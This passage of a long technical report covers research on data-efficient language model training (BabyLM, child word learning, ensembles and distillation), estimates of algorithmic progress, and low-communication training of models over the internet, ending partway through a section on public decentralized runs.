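In BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train the best language model they can on a fixed number of words. One track allows 100 million words. Another allows 10 million, which is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supplied the text for the first round. Transcribed or scripted speech made up 56% of it, and about 40% was meant for children or suitable for them. Film subtitles were the largest source, at 31%.

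Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best-known set, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. In other tests, the model gets some extra training on a language task and is then scored on that task.

The overall winners in 2023, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, used a relative of BERT, a 2018 model from Google. Models of this type learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. On the challenge's tests, the winning entries beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, but those tests concentrate on grammar and short language tasks and leave out most of what Llama 2 learned. Many entrants tried showing the model easy text first and harder text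 later, but this mostly failed.

Charpentier and Samuel also won the second round, in 2024, with GPT-BERT, which trains one network to predict both hidden words and next words. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. One person scores about 90%, and the pooled answers of the 20 people who took the test score 96%.

GPT-BERT's training text was not very childlike, however. Only a third of it came from the BabyLM collection. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a larger language model that had been trained on far more than 100 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between an entry's training compute and its score, so part of the apparent improvement in data efficiency comes from using more compute.

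Entrants in those two rounds could repeat the text as often as they liked. From the third round, in 2025, the organisers allowed at most ten passes, which still lets a model read a billion words in total. The winners of both text tracks kept the GPT-BERT design but changed the training program to hide easy words less often. The round's main finding was that ordering the text by hand doesn't reliably help, but letting the model's own predictions determine what it trains on makes a substantial difference. The fourth round, in 2026, keeps the ten-pass limit and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

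*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from the first three rounds and from related work, without running new experiments. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people on any of the grammar tests it covers. GPT-BERT still had the best BLiMP score.

BLiMP probably overstates how much grammar the models have learned, because it covers constructions that turn up in almost any text. PoSH-Bench tests rarer ones, which linguists have long used to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A version of GPT-2, a 2019 design from OpenAI, scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words. It did barely better than guessing on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five,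 when their grammar is close to an adult's.

More surprisingly, training on childlike text made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn grammar in different ways. They caution that it shows only that today's models haven't managed without inborn grammar on as little data as a child gets, not that a learner needs it.

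### What models learn from the talk in one home

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts of what individual children actually heard, rather than a dataset that is 31% film subtitles. The transcripts came from video recorded from the child's viewpoint in 20 English-speaking homes, with children between 6 months and 3 years old. The researchers trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, and further models on mixtures of families. They used four types of model with 30 to 124 million parameters, and repeated every run five times.

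The table gives the results for the larger GPT-2 model.

| Test | Score from guessing | Average single family (142,000 tokens) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50% | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Whether a new kind of thing shares its category's properties | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Everyday world knowledge | 50% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Agreement with people on which words are similar (correlation) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

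The models' grammar improves with more data, but their knowledge of the world stays at chance. This isn't a fair test of whether models learn as well as children, because all 20 families together supplied about 2.1 million words. That is no more than one child hears in a year with little speech, and one-year-olds also know little about the world.

The researchers also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and adults. Scores rose steadily on all four tests, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. That could mean models just need more words than the families provided, but GPT-4 wrote the conversations, so they also contain some information from GPT-4's own training. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home contains too little about the wider world, and that books and outings may supply the rest.

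Content mattered as well as quantity, since models trained on similar amounts of transcript from different families had scores that differed by several points. The researchers' analysis suggests that models learn better from text that covers a broader range of language and is more consistently structured. A small group could therefore make up for some missing data by choosing its text well, though nothing in these results comes near making up for having thousands of times less data.

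### Children speed up

A child may need to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. Frank (2026) tried to measure this change in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using records of 1,841 children learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. On at least three occasions between the ages of 8 months and 3 years, each child's parents had ticked off the words the child said.

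In his model, each child has an ability and each word a difficulty, and the odds that the child says the word depend on the difference between the two. Ability rises with age:

ability = starting level + κ × log(age ÷ reference age) + a constant

The odds of saying a given word therefore grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ (kappa). If κ is 1, an hour of hearing speech counts the same at any age, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. If κ is higher, later hours count for more. Frank's estimates of the average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of records. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

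He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech from conversations with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he estimated how fast the model's knowledge of it built up, on the same scale. The values clustered around 1, both when he followed a single model through training and when he trained a series of models to completion on larger and larger samples. Each increase in data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error, whereas for children the proportion grew.

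This is the year's most interesting result for the question of a small group, because it offers a reason for the gap. A learner that gets better at learning needs much less experience in total. But Frank fitted curves to records and didn't intervene in anybody's learning, so he can't say what causes the acceleration. One possibility is that the brain matures and memory and processing get faster, in which case software could start with the mature version. The other is that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones, in which case the learning method itself has to produce the improvement. Another limitation is that the records show what children say, which depends partly on how talkative they are.

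The models he tested were small and conventional. Much larger models pick up a new word from a few examples in the prompt, but usually only after training on vastly more text than a child hears, and nobody has shown that this much text is necessary.

### Spending more computing on the same text

The experiments so far mostly test what a model can learn from little text. AI companies have a related worry, because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to figures that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite as motivation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the text at 200 million tokens and studied how good a model could get with unlimited compute.

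The obvious approach is to train the model on the same text again. This helps for a few passes, but then the model starts to memorise. Its predictions keep improving on the training text but get worse on new text, which is called overfitting. Making the model bigger also leads to overfitting.

Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Training keeps restoring the parameters that encode recurring patterns in the text, while those that encode accidental details fade. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times stronger than normal. With it, bigger models were reliably better, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

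They also used an ensemble. They trained several models separately on the same text, each from different random starting values, and averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is more accurate than any one of them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

They express the gain as a ratio:

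data efficiency gain = text the ordinary recipe would need ÷ text the new recipe used

The best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, achieved a measured 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is less safe because it is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, based on several curves fitted one on top of another. The ordinary recipe was also a strong baseline, since it already repeated the text and used the best model size.

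Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to make a prediction. To avoid most of that compute, the researchers had an eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a single new model on that text and the original data. The new model was an eighth of the size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *q0*. They used the setting of the Slowrun, an open challenge that fixes the text at 100 million tokens of web pages, or about 75 million words. Their model has 1.8 billion parameters, 18 for each token in that text.

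They changed the recipe in three ways. First, they saved a copy of the model every two passes instead of training each member from scratch, and raised the learning rate after each copy so that the model moved on to a different solution. After the first few copies, each new one also learned to match the previous copy's predictions, which contain more information than the text alone. If the previous copy rates "sofa" almost as likely as "couch", the next one learns that the words are similar. Finally, they used a small amount of text kept out of training to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

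The gain was about 12 after 256 passes and 12.9 after 960. Eight separately trained models, with 256 passes in total, reached about 10. Scores on school-level questions also improved but remained modest. The 960-pass system had read about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. It got 49% right on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school tests, where guessing would get about 25%.

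### What the savings cost in computing

The small group has few chips as well as little text, so it matters what these gains cost. The formula for training compute gives a good estimate. The q0 system made 960 passes over 100 million tokens with 1.8 billion parameters:

6 × 1.8e9 × 1e8 × 960 ≈ 1.0e21 FLOP

Producing the earlier copy's predictions increases the compute by up to a third, to about 1.4e21 FLOP. The same method gives the other rows of the table. The row for the ensemble of Kim and colleagues is based on an assumed 16 passes per model, the number their rule of thumb implies.

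| Recipe | Tokens of text | Training compute in FLOP | Time on the reference cluster | Data efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 1.3e20 | 9 hours | 3.75 |
| Slowrun, eight separate models | 100 million | 2.8e20 | 19 hours | about 10 |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million | 3.7e20 | 26 hours | about 12 |
| q0, 960 passes | 100 million | 1.4e21 | 4 days | about 12.9 |

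Kim and colleagues' gain isn't directly comparable with the others, because the two papers measure gains against different standard training recipes. The times are also based on the cluster running at its usual efficiency. Ensembles make that easier to achieve, because their members don't need to exchange anything while they train.

These runs are small by the standards of the previous section, but they take a lot of extra computing to save text. If the ordinary recipe used a model of the same size and read 12.9 times as much text once, the 960-pass run would have used about 100 times as much computing to save a factor of 13 in text. The ratio would be even higher if the ordinary model were smaller. Returns also fall quickly. Going from 256 passes to 960 takes nearly four times as much computing and raises the gain only from 12 to 12.9.

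A group could still apply the method to the 500 million tokens a person might meet by the age of 20. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, the model would have 9 billion parameters and fit in one node's memory. With five times the text and five times the parameters, training would take 25 times the compute, or a little over three months on the cluster.

If the gain of 12.9 held at that scale, the group would have, after three months, a system about as good as an ordinary model trained on 6.5 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 46 times as many in 2020, and the biggest models today are trained on at least 1,500 times as many. Kim and colleagues found gains of similar size with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, so it is reasonable to assume the gain would hold. But even a gain ten times as large would leave the group short of GPT-3.

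With known methods, extra computing stops adding knowledge long before a year on 32 chips is used up, so the cluster's speed isn't the obstacle here. A 256-pass run on a child's 100 million words would take about two days on the cluster, which means a group could try well over a hundred ideas a year. If a much better method exists and its advantage is visible at this scale, finding it wouldn't require a large data centre.

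### Is it fair to count only words?

Many researchers think the 75,000-fold gap comes largely from comparing the wrong things. A child learns what a dog is by seeing, hearing and touching dogs, and then learns the word as a label, whereas a language model has to infer everything about dogs from sentences.

A child gets more data than a language model if sensory input is counted as well as words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig eyes, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over 13 years, at 14 waking hours a day, that adds up to roughly 300 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, a fifteenth as much.

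Raw volume can't be the explanation, though, because people who are blind from birth miss almost all of that data and grow up to be just as intelligent. A person therefore doesn't need hundreds of terabytes. Most of what the eye sends is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Blind children still touch things, move around and talk to people, so their experience is far richer than text.

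Experiments with models haven't settled the matter. The second BabyLM round had a track for learning from pictures and text together, and entrants still had trouble making good use of the pictures. That is weak evidence against the objection, because the problem may be the methods rather than pictures as a source of knowledge. The near-total lack of world knowledge in the *Baby Scale* models fits the objection rather well.

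Children also choose what to look at and what to ask, while a language model is trained on whatever text comes next. The third BabyLM round gives some evidence that this difference matters, because selecting text according to the model's own predictions made a difference and a fixed order from easy to hard mostly didn't. Neither experiment let a model act and observe the consequences.

Much of what looks like fast learning in people is knowledge they already have. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. Players needed more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with less than two for the original.

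Language models also benefit from a head start. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model that Meta had already pretrained and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a model trained in the original way on 73 billion. Part of that gain came from better training settings, but the result still shows that a pretrained model can learn a new subject from much less text.

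However, a head start acquired during life still counts as experience, and the genome has little room for inherited knowledge. Frank's results also count against inheritance as the full explanation. A fixed stock of inborn knowledge would raise a child's starting level, but Frank found a difference in how fast learning accelerates. Inherited learning rules could produce that difference, but then what machines lack is a learning method.

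Kim and colleagues' curves also bear on Cannell's argument that brains learn from little data because they are so large. They estimated that, with strong weight decay, a single model of unlimited size would improve data efficiency by a factor of only 2.29. This estimate extrapolates from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than a brain by any measure, and applies to one kind of network. Still, if size were the main reason brains need so little data, one would expect a larger gain.

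The objection undermines the figure of 75,000, which compares all of a model's data with a small part of a child's. It is weaker evidence that today's methods are nearly as efficient as people. If the objection is right, the small group also faces a harder problem. At two bytes per token, 300 terabytes of visual data would be 150 trillion tokens, and training a 20-billion-parameter model on them would take the reference cluster about 140 years. The group would have to discard at least 99% of the data without losing what a child learns from it.

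### Learning quickly at one thing

Some programs learn a narrow task from about as much practice as a person gets. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns Atari video games from about two hours of play. It builds a model of how the game behaves and trains in that model, so it uses computing in place of more play. Its median score across 26 games was 1.29 times the human benchmark, and it beat that benchmark in 15 of them. It did terribly in games that demand long exploration before any reward, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people.

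It also learns each game separately and doesn't have to talk, read or understand anything outside the game. Nobody has published a system that starts from scratch and learns the range of things a child learns from about as much experience. The text experiments come closest in grammar, where the best model is a few points below one person's score on an easy test. They fall far short on knowledge and reasoning. The largest gain measured in these experiments from adding computing to a child-sized body of text is about 13, or 16 by the average score on school-type questions.

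## How fast the compute needed for a given ability has been falling

Studies of algorithmic progress track how the compute needed for a given ability falls as people find better methods and prepare better data, whereas the experiments with child-sized text measure what a model can learn from a fixed amount of data. The reference cluster would need 4,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training. If we know how fast the compute requirement falls each year, we can estimate when the cluster could reach the same abilities in a practical amount of time.

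### Two ways to measure it

The simpler way is to pick a test score and list every model that has reached it, with its release date and training compute. A line through the models that needed less compute than any before them shows how fast the requirement is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "lines on a graph". The method's weakness is that most of the lines pass through only a handful of models.

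The measured fall in compute also depends on the score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an early example, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012. They would have measured less progress with an easier target, because an old method can reach an easy score with a little more compute. With a very hard target, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the improvement would count as algorithmic.

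The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known rule for how badly a language model predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. The researchers then let N and D count for more each year, as if a newer model had more parameters and had been trained on more text than it was. They measure progress by how fast these "effective" quantities grow.

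"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The statistical margin on the halving time is five to 14 months, which means a yearly fall of between fivefold and 1.8-fold. The real uncertainty is larger. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the formula treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any date, which they aren't, and Epoch AI accepts that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower.

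### Why the later estimates are higher

Tests wear out, because models reach full marks within a year or two, so long records are scarce. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests into one capability scale, the approach behind Epoch AI's index. They assumed that capability rises steadily with the natural logarithm of compute:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

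Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ only in size, and the researchers had only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Using k from a single family gives a factor of 4, 5 or 20, depending on the family, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

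The highest estimates come from fitting trend lines to data on recent models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published one in December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It estimates how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has reached it. Its author, Aaron Scher, fitted lines for twelve score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold in an average weighted by how much he trusted each line.

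The individual trend lines in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* show the compute needed for a given ability falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated fraction of the compute, but a week is too short for methods to improve that much. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other suspect model, and still got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold a year. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance of a rate between 2-fold and 200-fold.

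Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each analysis counts. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, that step alone cut the compute needed about tenfold. Scher's figure includes that gain, though a reader on LessWrong objected that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. The same reader suspected that developers increasingly train with the tests in mind. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers know that a result is possible and often know how to achieve it.

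Epoch AI's best guess, which covers every kind of training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate's author, who also led both studies by Ho and colleagues, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### When 32 chips could match a model from 2025

If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the waiting time is

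years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, closing a 4,000-fold gap takes log₁₀(4,000) ÷ log₁₀(3), which is 3.60 ÷ 0.48, or about 7.5 years. The dates below count from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Yearly fall | Source | Years until Grok 4's ability takes one cluster-year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.5 | start of 2033 |
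| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 | early 2030 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 | early 2029 |
| 16 | MIRI, median line | 3 | mid-2028 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2 | mid-2027 |

The run would then take another year. An error of a factor of two in Grok 4's compute shifts these dates by eight months at most, but they depend much more on the rate. Scher's range of 2 to 200 times a year gives a wait of between 19 months and 12 years.

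Grok 4 may also be a poor starting point. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, came out less than three months later and reached the same band of the index Scher used, 65 or above. Its training took an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP, under 1% of Grok 4's. Starting from DeepSeek's figure, the reference cluster's gap is 29-fold instead of 4,000-fold. That gap would take about three years to close if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and ten months if it fell 60-fold a year. The comparison is rough, since two models in the same band of a test average can differ considerably in other ways, but it shows that one company's lavish use of chips can account for much of the larger gap.

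Scher used his estimate to forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on Artificial Analysis's index after about 1.9e23 FLOP of training, which the reference cluster could supply in under 18 months. His most persistent critic in the discussion predicted 3e23, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested. No one appears to have checked the outcome, and doing so now would be awkward because the index has changed. On the version described in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the best model of June 2026 scored only 60.

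All of these dates are for matching a model that already exists. The trend measures how long it takes, after some model first reaches a score, for others to reach it with less compute. No model of any size has learned as a person does, so the trend has no starting point from which to project a date for human-level learning. A cluster that matched Grok 4 in 2028 or 2033 would have a system with Grok 4's test scores, which would probably also need as much training text as Grok 4 did.

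The compute needed for a given ability can fall while the data needed rises. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to model size, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues calculated that, for the largest models of the time, following the new rule cut the compute needed for a given quality of prediction by a factor of two to four. This counts as algorithmic progress, although it works by training a smaller model on more text.

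Their formula tracks effective text separately from effective parameters, and most of the progress seemed to be in effective text. This is weak evidence of better learning, because small adjustments to the fit change the split, and cleaning up text also makes it count as more "effective". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a talk transcribed in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that the amount of training data models need has fallen much in recent years.

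### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A threefold fall every year comes to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small models, swapped out one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested factors, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

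The researchers began to find the missing factor of several hundred when they compared models of different sizes. Today's language models are Transformers, a 2017 design that replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the two curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. The Chinchilla rule contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000 than 100 is.

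The reference cluster's 1.3e23 FLOP per year is ten times the amount in that calculation, which is enough for a group to get the Transformer's full advantage. But xAI almost certainly had that advantage too. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress since 2017 came from laboratories getting more out of the Transformer as they bought more chips. A group trying to match a 2025 model can't count that gain again, so it needs improvements that came later.

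In one illustration, a series of ever larger modern Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, its advantage is a constant factor of two, so the yearly progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but the second is the better guide for a group whose chips don't change.

A new design whose advantage also grew with size would help the group a great deal, especially in copying the largest models. But in a small experiment, it might look unremarkable or even worse than the design it replaces. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute makes such improvements harder both to discover and to use.

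There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this work. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated their curve by a factor of about 100,000. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which an explanation based on size doesn't account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the same finding, which is that researchers may have found improvements that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, people who had to work with few chips might find other improvements, and past results would be a poor guide to their chances.

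Secrecy could slow a small group down even if its size doesn't. If a company keeps a better method or dataset secret, only that company benefits. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that developers with small budgets would then take longer to catch up, but would still do so as long as some progress remained public.

### Better text, and larger models as teachers

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress came from better training data. Companies used to train models on raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more of it and have models generate the rest.

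Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12. Switching to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newer text and recipes reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, about half the classic estimate.

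Their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about 40 minutes on the reference cluster, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also left out reinforcement learning and text written by other models, which have produced much of the recent improvement. So 1.57 a year is probably too low for the field as a whole, though it may be about right for a group working alone with public recipes and public text. At that rate, closing the 4,000-fold gap takes 18 years.

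Byrnes, who made the low estimates of the brain's computing needs, gives an even lower figure for progress in the learning method itself. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that improvements to the core method since the Transformer have cut the compute needed by at most a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for code that suits the chips better, and 8 for better text. The split is his guess, and he stresses that he has never trained a language model. At 30% a year, closing the 4,000-fold gap would take over 30 years.

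The biggest savings come from distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and used 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Most published compute figures also leave out the larger model, so savings that depend on someone else's data centre look like improvements in method.

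This is a problem for the fastest estimates. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded the distilled models they could identify from their main analysis, whereas Scher kept them in, arguing that anyone trying to catch up will use existing models if they can. He is right about that, and including them is better for estimating when a low-compute copy will be possible. But a rate that includes distillation doesn't show what a group could achieve without a large model to learn from. Distillation also gives no access to abilities beyond those of the larger model, so it makes copies possible sooner without advancing the frontier.

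OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from comparisons like this that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of two to five each year. But the causes of the improvement are hard to separate. A LessWrong reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

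### Starting from a model somebody else trained

A group that only wants the abilities of a recent model can download an open-weight one instead of waiting for these trends to continue. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

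The lag is longer in some areas. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often rent the open models from outside providers, some of which run them badly. Even a doubled lag is only eight months, compared with the years in the table above.

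Running such a model depends more on memory than on speed. At two bytes per parameter, one node of the reference cluster can hold a trained model of up to 320 billion parameters, and the whole cluster can hold one of up to 1.3 trillion. Training smaller models further takes little compute. Training an open model of 20 billion parameters on another 10 billion tokens requires 1.2e21 FLOP, which would take the cluster three to four days. The group could write those tokens itself, buy them, or generate them with a larger model. Companies can cut off access to a closed model, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's staff, but they can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

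By downloading or distilling a model, the group gets the result of somebody else's training run. The parameters store what the model learned from trillions of tokens, but teaching it something new uses the same procedure that needed all that text. The stored knowledge does reduce the training needed for related subjects, as Kim and colleagues found with mathematical text. This benefit should shrink as the new subject gets further from the model's training data. People have their greatest advantage over models on such unfamiliar subjects, and neither downloading nor distilling gives the group a method that closes the gap. The open model may still help the group look for one, since it can write code and help run experiments.

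## Training runs carried out over the internet on scattered chips

The estimates for the reference cluster assume that 32 chips lose little by being spread over four places. Evidence on this comes from several groups that have trained language models over the internet and published how long their machines spent computing, how long they sat idle and how good the resulting models were.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

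When several nodes train one model in the ordinary way, called data parallelism, each keeps a complete copy of the model and works on different text. At every step, each node calculates a correction to the parameters, the nodes average their corrections, and each applies the average to its copy. This keeps the copies identical, but no node can start the next step until the average has arrived.

The corrections take up as much space as the model itself. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 GB, or 128 gigabits. Sending this much data at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s), an ordinary broadband speed, takes about 21 minutes, and the usual way of averaging makes each node send up to twice as much. One node of the reference cluster would need only about 20 seconds to train such a model on 400,000 tokens, a reasonable amount for one step, so it would spend more than 98% of its time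 waiting for data transfers.

Data centres avoid the problem with special networks that carry up to 3.2 terabits per second between nodes (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). At that speed, the 16 GB arrives in 0.04 seconds. Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over internet links would take 5,000 years.

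### Low-communication training

The nodes can wait less if they exchange less often and send less each time. In low-communication training they do both. Most current versions descend from a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each node trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, 500 in most of the experiments.
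3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from those it started with, and sends the difference.
4. The nodes average the differences.
5. An "outer update" moves the shared copy by the average difference, plus part of its movement in earlier rounds.
6. Every node takes the new shared copy and begins the next round.

Without the part carried over from earlier rounds, the outer update is

new shared copy = old shared copy − α × average difference

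where α sets how far the shared copy moves. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and four nodes finish their local steps with 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58. The differences are −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08, and their average is −0.05. If α is 1, the new value is 0.55, the same as averaging the four models. Plain averaging worked poorly in the experiments. Carrying over some of the earlier movement, which engineers call momentum, worked much better, because it speeds up changes that keep pointing the same way from round to round.

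With eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training that used as much text and computing, while sending 500 times less data. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in predicting text where lower is better, was 15.02 against 15.30. Douillard and colleagues also found that exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by a modest 2.9%. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters. Most of their runs also began from a model that had already had some ordinary training, though starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

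Later versions also compress what the nodes send. In one called SparseLoCo, a node sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, rounding each to 2 bits and adding 12 bits to record its position. This cuts the traffic 146-fold compared with sending every difference as a four-byte number. The node keeps whatever it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

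SparseLoCo could realistically cut the time to send the 16 GB from 21 minutes to about 18 seconds. Its compression factor of 146 would give about 9 seconds, but that factor is halved when the comparison is with two-byte numbers. With an exchange every 30 steps, the node would work for nearly ten minutes between exchanges, so an 18-second transfer would hardly slow it down.

### The public runs

In 2021, volunteers trained a small model together on consumer hardware. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the run took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on eight V100s.

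INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect organised in October and November 2024, was much larger. Thirty providers in North America, Europe and Asia lent computers, and the run used up to 14 nodes at once, each with eight H100s. It took 42 days to train a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each node trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then the nodes exchanged the changes they had made to the model's weights. The exchange typically took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States, which left them computing 96% of the time, and nearly eight minutes when they were spread over three continents, which left them computing 83% of the time.

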